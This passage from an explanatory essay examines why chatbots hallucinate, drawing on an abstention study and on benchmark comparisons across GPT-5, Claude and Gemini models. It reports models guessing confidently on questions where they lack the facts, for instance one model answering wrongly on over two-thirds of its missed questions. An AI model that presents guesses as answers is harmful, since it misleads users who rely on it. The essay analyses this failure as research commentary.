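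A short test by Fan and colleagues fits this account. Some of its 350 questions were about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and others were about ones that don't exist. Models often abstained on the invented items and tended to guess on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a real but little-known item leaves enough of a trace in the training text to make a guess seem worthwhile. A coffee machine from a famous brand could have the same effect if the chatbot had learned about the brand but not the reset procedure for that machine.

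A model trained only to continue text is unlikely to refuse by default, so the "can't answer" response in Claude 3.5 Haiku presumably comes from later training. If so, later training reduced hallucination, and the remaining errors occur when the model answers because a subject is familiar, even though it lacks the relevant facts. The study doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning produced the default refusal, or whether raters' preferences made it easier to switch off. It also examined only a small number of prompts in one model.

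### What differences between chatbots can show

Chatbots also differ in size, pretraining text, example replies, rewards for checkable tasks and hidden instructions, so a lower error rate doesn't mean that a chatbot had more careful raters. Sometimes one name covers different models. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes models by month because an updated GPT-5.6 Sol went into ChatGPT while the July version stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

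A model's settings can also affect how often it hallucinates. On the legal questions in HalluHard, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at high effort. Both figures are for the same model, so differences in preference data can't explain the gap. For Claude Opus 4.5, changing the effort setting made almost no difference.

Comparisons within a family of models are a little more informative. HalluHard's average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. If OpenAI trained all three on similar preferences, which it hasn't confirmed, the differences would come largely from what the models know and can do. That would support the view that many unsupported claims begin as gaps in knowledge, regardless of what raters later reward.

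A model can know a lot and still guess often. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model on the Artificial Analysis test, but it gave wrong answers to more than two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right, instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of such questions.

Argon's rate is also evidence against Almeida's strongest claim, that hallucination is intrinsic to optimising for human preference. If Google trained Argon partly on human preferences, as most large developers do, then such training doesn't force a chatbot to guess. The rate doesn't show whether Google told raters to value abstention, rewarded it through automatic checks or used some other method. Each would imply something different about what raters reward without guidance.
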